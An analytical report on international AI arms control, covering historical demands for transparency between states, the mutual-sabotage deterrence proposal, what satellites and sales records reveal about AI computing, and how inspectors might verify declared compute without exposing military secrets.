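Of the factors that can turn a demand for transparency into a provocation, the threatened consequence of refusal has the most evidence behind it. Threats can raise a target's resolve, and they can also fail against a target that would like to comply. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) adds that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so.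 A powerful state that wants an answer therefore has to show that it won't punish a rival that gives a satisfactory one.

Removing every threat has a drawback, though. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, show with a model that the risk of provoking a target can make a signal of resolve more credible, because a state that did not care much would not risk making its opponent more determined. By the same logic, a rival might ignore a very gentle request because making it carried no risk for the state that asked.

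The evidence for private delivery is more indirect. Shuhei Kurizaki argued in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that private threats can work because the target can give way without public humiliation, and the Chinese survey results are consistent with his argument. None of these studies compared a public request for information with a private one. Privacy would not remove the risk entirely. Dafoe and colleagues, drawing on work by Robert Trager, note that even a private message can reveal a conflict of interest serious enough to make the recipient look for allies or build more weapons.

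A prior legal basis should make a demand less provocative because the target state agreed to such demands before anyone had a reason to make them. The experimental support comes from studies of individuals. Pavey and colleagues (2021) found that telling people what they must not do provoked more reactance than telling them what they should do, and that the request's perceived legitimacy partly explained the difference. But the effect was stronger when the message came from an authoritative source, so official authority is not the same as legitimacy. A state may accept that a treaty permits a demand and still resent the country making it.

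Offering the same access in return may also make a demand less provocative, for similar reasons. The Stockholm rules of 1986 gave every participating state the same right to inspect, so being inspected did not mark a state as a suspect. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to accept those rules, and no experiment described here varied whether the asker made such an offer.

There is no direct evidence on whether specific questions provoke less than general ones. A question about one building's power use is easier to answer than "why are you arming?", and it gives the target less reason to suspect that the asker is looking for secrets. But it also reveals that someone has been watching the building. There is firmer support in theory for the claim that answering can harm an innocent state, since in the disclosure models discussed earlier, states stay silent when an answer would expose too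 much. A state that refuses for this reason may not be angry, but the asker could mistake its silence for defiance and respond with a threat that does provoke it.

### Austria-Hungary and Serbia, 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary suspected Serbian officials of helping him. On 23 July it gave Serbia ten demands and 48 hours to accept them. The sixth required Serbia to open a judicial inquiry into accomplices on its territory and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part.

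Serbia accepted many of the demands, some with reservations. It rejected a foreign role in the inquiry, saying this would breach its constitution and criminal law. But it offered to share findings in particular cases and to refer the dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. Austria-Hungary broke off relations that evening and declared war three days later.

Austria-Hungary's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia was provocative for more than its 48-hour deadline. The OSCE gives states the same time to explain unusual military activity, and Ukraine used that rule in its requests to Russia, but the rule only requires a statement. Austria-Hungary demanded that its officials take part in Serbia's investigation and that Serbia suppress newspapers and dismiss army officers, under an obvious threat of war. It also did not want a satisfactory answer. At a council in Vienna on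 7 July, every minister except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, had favoured demands so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them.

Austria-Hungary had grounds for suspicion when it sent Serbia an ultimatum in July 1914, since the head of Serbian military intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević, had helped to organise the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that the ultimatum was milder than the terms NATO put to Yugoslavia in 1999, and he reads the Serbian reply as skilful evasion. The sixth demand would have let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in Serbia's inquiry into the plot. Serbia may have rejected it to protect its sovereignty, its own officers or both.

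A different kind of inquiry had worked ten years earlier. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. After days of war talk, Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission of five admirals, including one from each side, and Russia paid compensation. Russia could accept the commission because Britain would not judge the case alone. Russia also had less to hide, because nobody disputed whose ships had fired.

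### North Korea, 1993

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, so it might have more than it had declared. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and samples from there could have helped settle the question. On 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which North Korea's safeguards agreement permitted if routine visits did not provide enough information.

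North Korea refused, claiming that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. On 25 February the agency's board called on it to comply within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

North Korea complained mainly that the United States and South Korea had just resumed Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise they had cancelled the year before, and that the IAEA had relied on American intelligence. Both complaints had some substance, because the agency's request looked less neutral when the evidence came from an enemy holding an exercise next door. But the request had a strong legal basis and concerned a narrow technical question, so North Korea could probably have answered it without great harm if it had nothing to hide.

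North Korea's next moves suggest that fear and guilt both played a part. In June, after talks in New York, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect. The assurances kept North Korea in the treaty, as one would expect from Pauly's argument, but it still did not admit inspectors to the two sites. If wounded pride had been the only obstacle, better treatment should have persuaded it to open them. The American-North Korean agreement of 1994 put off the question of the two sites for years, and the later visit to Kumchang-ri did not settle it.

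### Russia's biological weapons complaints, 2022

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia publicly accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States, which had funded laboratory safety and disease monitoring there under a 2005 agreement, rejected the charge. In June Russia invoked Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which members consult one another about problems, and 89 member states took part in a formal meeting in Geneva in August and September.

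Russia put detailed questions to the United States and Ukraine, including one about an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes. Both answered, but the states at the meeting could not agree on whether the answers were sufficient. In October Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten members abstained.

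Russia's questions had a legal basis, and many were specific. The United States and Ukraine could answer them without unacceptable harm, and did, while calling the allegations disinformation. There is little sign that the complaint hardened either government's resolve, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so its resolve could hardly have risen. Because Russia had announced its conclusion three months before it asked for consultations, few governments had reason to think that any answer would change its position.

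Even a truthful state can prove little under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, so a sincere government in Russia's place would also have received mainly documents and assurances. If states repeatedly use the procedure for propaganda, others could be slower to believe an honest complaint later.

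| | Serbia, 1914 | North Korea, 1993 | United States and Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior legal basis | None for a joint inquiry | Safeguards agreement | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Reciprocity | None | Limited, as nuclear-armed states had no equivalent duty | Every member has the same right to ask |
| Specific question | Mixed with political demands | Yes | Mostly |
| Delivery | Formal note, sent to other powers the next day | Private requests, then a board resolution | Public accusations first |
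| Cost to an innocent state | High, because of the loss of sovereignty | Probably bearable | Bearable |
| Consequence of refusal | War | Referral to the Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Response | Partial acceptance | Refusal and withdrawal notice | Written answers |

A legal basis was not enough to secure an answer from North Korea. Serbia faced the heaviest threat but conceded more than North Korea did, so heavier threats did not consistently produce more resistance. Both states also had something to hide, which may explain their responses better than the way the demands were made. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

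### Inspection under threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) in order to dominate, rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

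Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that built such a system alone might overpower its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so waiting would put the rivals' survival at risk. They think that states already have the means to interfere and that this kind of deterrence is close to the default. They want to make it more stable by clarifying how each side would escalate, placing large data centres away from cities, and helping rivals to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work. They also suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a project on site and report only whether it complied.

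Fujimoto and Benz call MAIM a prominent example of military AI arms control, which they define as a set of diplomatic frameworks. The label is awkward because a government can threaten sabotage without any agreement with its rival. An inspection system would need an agreement, and it is far from clear whether a threatened state would accept one.

Inspection could help an innocent state by preventing an attack based on a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sabotage would mean a loss of 100 for the state, and that the chance of sabotage is 30% if it refuses inspectors and 10% if it admits them. Admitting them reduces its expected loss from sabotage by 20. If the visit would also expose secrets worth 10, the state still gains 10 overall. But inspectors might also learn where the site is vulnerable. If that raised the chance of sabotage after a visit to 25%, the reduction would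 be only 5, less than the value of the exposed secrets, and the state would refuse.

The threatening state could discourage refusal by making sabotage more certain, but this might also make its promise of restraint less believable. Iran's recent experience would make such a promise even harder to believe, because it showed other governments that admitting inspectors does not rule out an attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran was not a fully compliant state when it was attacked, since it had long exceeded the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal and the agency's board had just found it in breach of its safeguards obligations.

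Critics have mostly questioned the deterrent itself. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence and warned that sabotage could fail or lead to a wider conflict. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that rivals could see enough of each other's projects or agree on what would justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government watching chips and data centres might miss an advance in algorithms, or attack a harmless project because it looks large.

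Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or a precise red line, and that the alternatives have serious problems. Governments sometimes keep their red lines vague on purpose. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) observed that American officials avoided defining exactly how much Russian aggression against Ukraine they would tolerate, but made clear that an invasion would bring "massive" economic consequences. Russia invaded anyway, though this does not show that a more exact threat would have worked.

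The reply is stronger for deterrence than for inspection. A vague threat may make a rival cautious, but inspectors need a standard to judge the evidence against, and a state that admits them wants to know what findings will keep it safe. Arnold's objection would also be weaker if inspectors could see what satellites miss, so supporters of MAIM have a good reason to want inspections.

An inspection demanded under an explicit threat of sabotage would probably provoke more than it reassured, because it combines a severe threat with weak assurances and could help the threatening state plan an attack. Inspection is more likely to work if both sides open comparable sites, a third party sends the inspectors, and a disputed finding leads first to consultation. A leader could then present the visit as an exchange rather than a surrender, although the background fear of sabotage would remain.

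### The risk of not asking

Staying silent to avoid a provocation can also be dangerous, because a government that never asks may act on a mistaken suspicion. It might restrict trade, deploy more weapons or prepare sabotage, and the rival could find any of these more provocative than a question. Under the spiral model, each side would then see the other's response as confirmation of its fears.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is secretly building a dangerous system. Confronting an innocent rival would do 100 units of harm, as would trusting a guilty one. Without more evidence, the government confronts its rival, and the expected harm is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Now suppose it can first ask a question that half of innocent states can answer convincingly and no guilty state can. It will trust a rival that answers convincingly and confront any other. The chance that it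 confronts an innocent rival falls to 20%, so the expected harm falls to 20. Asking is worthwhile unless the anger it causes does more than 20 units of harm.

If only one innocent state in ten can answer convincingly, the expected loss falls only to 36, and the question is worth asking only if the harm from the anger it causes is less than 4. Making a question easier for an innocent state to answer therefore increases how much offence it can cause and still be worth asking.

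Governments can ask hard questions without provoking a crisis. Edward Grey did so over German battleships in 1909. He made no threat, and the two governments already dealt with each other regularly. A government worried about a rival's computing sites would do better to start asking about them every year, while its suspicion is mild, than to wait until it is planning to confront the rival.

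## How much of a military AI buildup can be seen from outside?

A government that wants to ask a rival about its computing sites must first know the sites exist. It can find the largest ones in satellite images and estimate from company accounts how many chips the rival's firms have bought. Models, weapons software and the rival army's skill in using them are much harder to observe.

### Chip production and sales

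Outsiders can follow much of the trade in advanced AI chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train most AI models, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU*, the paper that describes this supply chain, examines how small a computing site could become before an international limit on it would be unenforceable.

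One estimate, which takes its figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million, or 78%, have a known owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million are almost certainly units of computing capacity and not physical chips. This fits the shares in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), where Google's 5 million or so H100-equivalents make up roughly a quarter of the world total. The ownership figures are also estimates. Epoch AI uses a statistical model that starts from the revenue Nvidia and other sellers report, then assigns chips to named companies based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, without following individual chips to their buildings.

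Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI treats as a single group, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could account for much of this, leaving about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That ceiling should not reassure the US government much, because the Chinese government could equip a military site with chips that a known Chinese company had bought openly, rather than with unaccounted-for ones. One per cent of the Chinese total would give a site 11,200 H100-equivalents, and estimates based on sales figures are not accurate to one per cent. The Chinese government has the same problem on a larger scale. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a thousandth of their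 share would be about 14,000 H100-equivalents.

The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Renting is legal and easier to document, but satellite images of China would not show chips rented abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

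Washington can probably see less and less of China's AI chip market. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, and the American government can demand sales records from Nvidia but not from Huawei.

China itself publishes some figures on its computing capacity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" in 2023, and a national capacity target of 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10^20 operations per second) for 2025. The target assumes 32-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI mostly counts 8-bit operations, which chips perform much faster. Nobody can compare the target with Epoch's figures without knowing which chips China has. A request for explanation that asks for a computing total should therefore specify the arithmetic precision.

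### Data centres and their power

A large AI data centre is hard to mistake for a warehouse when viewed closely. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. To work out how many chips are inside, they count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and subtract an allowance for lights and power supplies. This gives the power that the computers draw, which they divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

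Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, which almost exactly matched a permit. Its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

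Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". If analysts cannot establish who uses a well-documented site in Nebraska, they will have more trouble identifying the user of one in the interior of China.

Satellite and aerial images are especially useful for checking a claim about a known site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes two examples. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel frame was complete, but satellite images suggest that it was still only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus site, and photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. After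 public complaints xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. The photographs were decisive because the permits gave a number to check them against and because the plane could fly there, which a rival state could prevent by closing its airspace.

Finding an unknown site is harder. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. Epoch AI usually starts with a company announcement or a news report and then turns to the images. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a much lower figure, 15%, from an earlier edition of the database. Most of the sites it lists are American.

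Others have tried to fill the gap for China. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centres and discusses their connection to military ambitions. Strider sells strategic intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in finding such connections, but they may still be real.

### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. They take the figure from a single open-source project, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the smallest size the program can reliably detect could be well under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge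 that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Cooling equipment is one physical reason to expect a limit of roughly this size. A 10 MW data centre usually needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. There are exceptions even in the upper part of the range. Epoch AI knows of commercial buildings that can house tens of thousands of chips without the usual outward signs.

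The conversion from 10 MW to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes about one kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate from an Nvidia data sheet that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, 10 MW would power only about 7,700 chips. Newer chips do more computing for the same power, which raises the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 MW would support about 23,000, so a site just small enough to escape notice could do more than twice as much computing as the 10,000 figure suggests.

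A program that finds every large data centre may also flag many other buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 5,000 buildings of a plausible size and one of them is an undeclared data centre. If the program flags every data centre and 2% of other buildings, it will list about 101 buildings, each with about a 1% chance of being the data centre. Inspectors could not visit them all, just as the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban could not send inspectors to every unexplained tremor.

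A foreign government needs other evidence to shorten the list of possible sites. Electricity records would help, but it needs the utility's cooperation to get them, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW around the clock. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips. Spies and whistleblowers may also know where the data centre is.

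### What a hidden site could train

The 10 MW limit applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that analysts cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they describe the range as very uncertain.

Even the smaller size is enough for a substantial model. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. With 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, a hidden site would match that in:

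(2 × 10^25) ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

With 100,000 chips, the training run would take about six days. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. At that speed, 10,000 chips might need only 29 days. A government that asked its rival about computing sites once a year could miss the whole run.

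GPT-4 is far behind the best models of 2026, so this does not show that a hidden site could overtake the leading laboratories. How much a hidden site matters depends on what level of computing is dangerous, and experts disagree widely about that. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set strict limits on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000-chip site would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. It could also run a model trained elsewhere instead of training one.

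### Training runs and models

Nobody can watch a training run from outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the chips exchange their most distinctive traffic over an internal network, and that the data passing in and out reveals little. Heat is more useful, and FAS points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images at up to 3.5-metre resolution. Repeated images might show whether a supposed weather centre really warms up four times a day. But a site busy answering customers' queries could look much like one training a model.

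A rival may learn more from watching researchers than from watching buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. A rival can follow where they work and what they publish, and may notice if a well-known group suddenly stops publishing. It might also recruit one of them. Researchers could become a less valuable source as AI systems take over more of the research, because copies of an AI system don't change employers or discuss their work with friends.

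A rival can test a developer's publicly released model, but this shows only the minimum the developer can do, because it may have a better model that it hasn't released. The test can also underestimate the released model if it uses too little computing. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security* that since late 2024 developers have improved results by letting models spend more computing on reasoning before they answer. Many tasks that a model fails with little reasoning become possible with more. An analyst with a small budget might therefore report that a model cannot plan an operation when a government with a large data centre could get it to do so.

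### Weapons, command systems and the skill to use them

A drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human order. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to work out how inspectors might tell them apart. The software is invisible from outside, it may be too complex for inspectors to understand, and armies have good reasons to keep it secret. Many experts had concluded that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's code, which no army would allow.

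Mittelsteadt proposed inspecting only the part of a system that is relevant to the agreement. Suppose an agreement requires a human to decide each time a drone fires. The drone's makers would open the firing system to inspectors as a "verification zone". The rest, including the operating system, could stay closed in "quarantine zones", where inspectors would assume that AI might be present. Inspectors would then trace where the firing system gets its orders. The drone would pass if every order came from a human operator through parts they could examine, and fail if any order could come from a closed part.

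Inspectors could also check which subsystems contain AI chips. To detect later changes, they could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, which is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the program. Or they could fit a device that monitors the radiation a processor gives off as it runs. Mittelsteadt offered these as ideas for engineers to test and did not claim they would work on real weapons.

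The method has a gap that more engineering would not close. A drone could pass inspection because a person sends every order to fire, even if that person approves whatever target an AI system puts on the screen. The decision would then depend on software in a command post that the inspectors never saw. Updates are also a problem, because a changed hash shows that the code has changed but not whether the change was a harmless repair, so inspectors would have to return after each one.

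Without inspectors, a rival has to rely on espionage or on what armies and their suppliers choose to announce. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) reports, for example, that company announcements revealed that Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Such announcements give a product's name and purpose but don't show how often commanders follow its advice, and suppliers have reason to exaggerate.

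Operational skill is the hardest part of a buildup to judge. Outsiders can watch exercises, but an army may rehearse them until it looks good. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", meaning how well an army absorbs the technology. Pruet and colleagues wrote their paper at OpenAI, which benefits when governments adopt AI faster, but the point does not depend on who makes it.

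### A site can be visible without being distinguishable

An outside observer can see a cluster of chips without knowing whether an army uses it. The first variable in Vaynman and Volpe's framework, distinguishability, is how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones, and with AI this is hard. Hickey applied the framework to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and examined them from their inputs to the finished system. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could help sort battlefield casualties, and software that schedules commercial deliveries could schedule ammunition deliveries.

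Hickey thinks that, of the ingredients of AI, computing still offers the best chance of telling military uses from civilian ones, because data and algorithms are even less specific to either. Telling them apart becomes easier again at deployment if converting a civilian system to military use takes long enough for others to notice, though general-purpose models shorten that time.

| Part of the buildup | What outsiders can see | Can they tell military from civilian use? |
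|---|---|---|
| Chips | National totals, roughly | No |
| Data centres | Most sites above about 10 MW, if nobody hides them | Rarely, since guards or a military owner are only partial evidence |
| Training runs | Whether a site is busy | No |
| Models | Those that developers release | Rarely, because the same model can serve both |
| Weapons and command systems | The weapon, but not its software | The weapon is plainly military, but its degree of autonomy is hidden |
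| Operational skill | Exercises and actual fighting | Yes, once soldiers use the system |

Banks, hospitals and armies all use the same chips and models, so AI is also highly integrated, which puts its military use in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. But that label fits how a state uses computing better than how much it has. A rival can count cooling towers by satellite, which exposes few secrets and requires no visit. The United States and China might therefore be able to monitor each other's computing capacity, as the naval powers of the 1920s monitored battleships, even if neither would let the other see what the computers do. This would be useful only if the amount of computing were a reasonable measure of military strength.

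### Why computing is becoming a poorer guide to military strength

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and much of that research is too small to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. To reach the frontier, developers still need big clusters to find out which innovations to keep, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements give different benefits at different scales.

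The effect on detection grows over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training a model of some military value takes 100,000 chips today and that the requirement halves every year. After three years, training would take 12,500 chips. Today's 10 MW rule would just catch a site with that many chips, but at the chip density Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, the site would need only about 5.5 MW. A limit that observers can verify when two governments sign an agreement may therefore become unverifiable within five years.

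Training totals also leave out the computing a state uses to run its models. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. Most serve commercial purposes in peacetime, but in a crisis a government might take over some of them for intelligence analysis or planning, without building anything a satellite could photograph. Researchers have only begun to measure how developers divide their computing. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and answering queries, but it does not cover armies.

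A count of chips would also be a poor guide to the present military balance. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing, and the five largest American owners together have about 13 times as much. Hardly anyone in either government believes that American military AI is 13 times as strong. China's army may need only a small part of the country's chips, and either country may put a modest model into service while the other's better model waits for approval.

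*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. That could be true over the next decade even if chip counts predict little about a war next year, because a state with more computing can run more experiments and support a larger economy. For a government deciding what to ask a rival, chip and satellite figures are most useful for choosing which sites to ask about. To judge how dangerous the rival's army has become, the government would do better to study which systems the army's units have received and how they train with them.

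## How could inspectors check declared computing without learning military secrets?

Satellites and sales records can show roughly how much computing a site contains but not what the computers do, so a government that wants to know has to send inspectors inside. Even they may learn little. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical traces of this kind. Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips are running, and complete records would contain the models and data that the host most wants to protect.

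No rival states have publicly carried out such an inspection, but researchers have proposed how one might work. In most designs, the host declares its chips and the jobs they run, inspectors secure the hardware and record its activity, and computers that both sides accept repeat a small random sample of the work.

### Declaring the chips and the jobs

Suppose the rival agrees to open its new computing site. The two governments have promised to announce any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the rival says this site has not had one. It declares 100,000 chips and lists every job they ran in the past 90 days, with the number of chips and hours each job took. Most jobs answered customers' queries, and the rest trained small models or forecast the weather.

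A state's list of its declared computing gives inspectors specific claims to test, though it proves nothing by itself. But a rival can also learn from the list how much computing the state can gather for one task and how much it usually leaves idle.

The host can give inspectors a hash of each model instead of the model itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash does not reveal the model, but if the host later produces the file for a test, inspectors can recompute the hash and confirm that this is the model the host declared. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the host can no longer swap the file undetected.

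### Counting and sealing the hardware

Inspectors count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the declaration, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can remove or rewire the machines unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, because it requires access to the building but no new technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that most tamper-evident equipment would not affect the host's security. A seal, for example, shows only whether someone has opened a cabinet, so it reveals nothing about what the chips inside have computed. The inspectors are a greater risk, because they see the site's layout, power supply and guards.

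A correct count proves that the declared chips are present, but looking for others elsewhere still takes satellites, supply records and spies.

Inspectors could also rule out a large training run by checking a site's cables, without reading any code. For this, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Of all the methods, this one probably exposes the fewest secrets, but it may not work for long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

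### Recording activity without reading it

If the chips need fast connections for legitimate work, inspectors have to monitor the traffic on those connections. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using network taps, which are devices that copy the data on a cable. The taps would turn each batch of traffic into a hash and send only the hashes to the inspecting government. The host would store the original data on its own premises.

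The host fears that the tap could be used to leak secrets, so a glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, and the host checks the hashes against its own data. A message might also be hidden in the timing or colour of the tap's light pulses, so the host passes the signal through its own relay, which generates fresh pulses. The inspecting government then fears that the relay will alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the inspectors' equipment. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, but both have to trust the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

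The hashes prove that the host fixed its records before it knew which ones inspectors would ask to see. They don't show whether the traffic was harmless, and they miss any data that bypasses the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a hidden channel could carry about one gigabyte in 90 days, which is far too little for the largest models but enough for a small model with 500 million parameters or a great deal of text.

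Inspectors could also use power meters to check declared computing. Baker and colleagues propose looking for declared jobs that run unnecessarily slowly, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and electrical patterns that do not fit the declared work. Inspectors would learn less about a host's secrets from a meter than from a network tap, but they could also prove less. Ansari cites software that identified AI training across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who are.

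Inspectors can then add up the computing they have confirmed, which the literature calls compute accounting. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If confirmed jobs account for 95% of them, 10.8 million chip-hours remain. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, those hours allow about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The site could not have hidden a run above the agreed 10^26 FLOP in that gap, but it could have done most of the computing that Epoch AI thinks went into GPT-4.

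### Repeating a sample of the work

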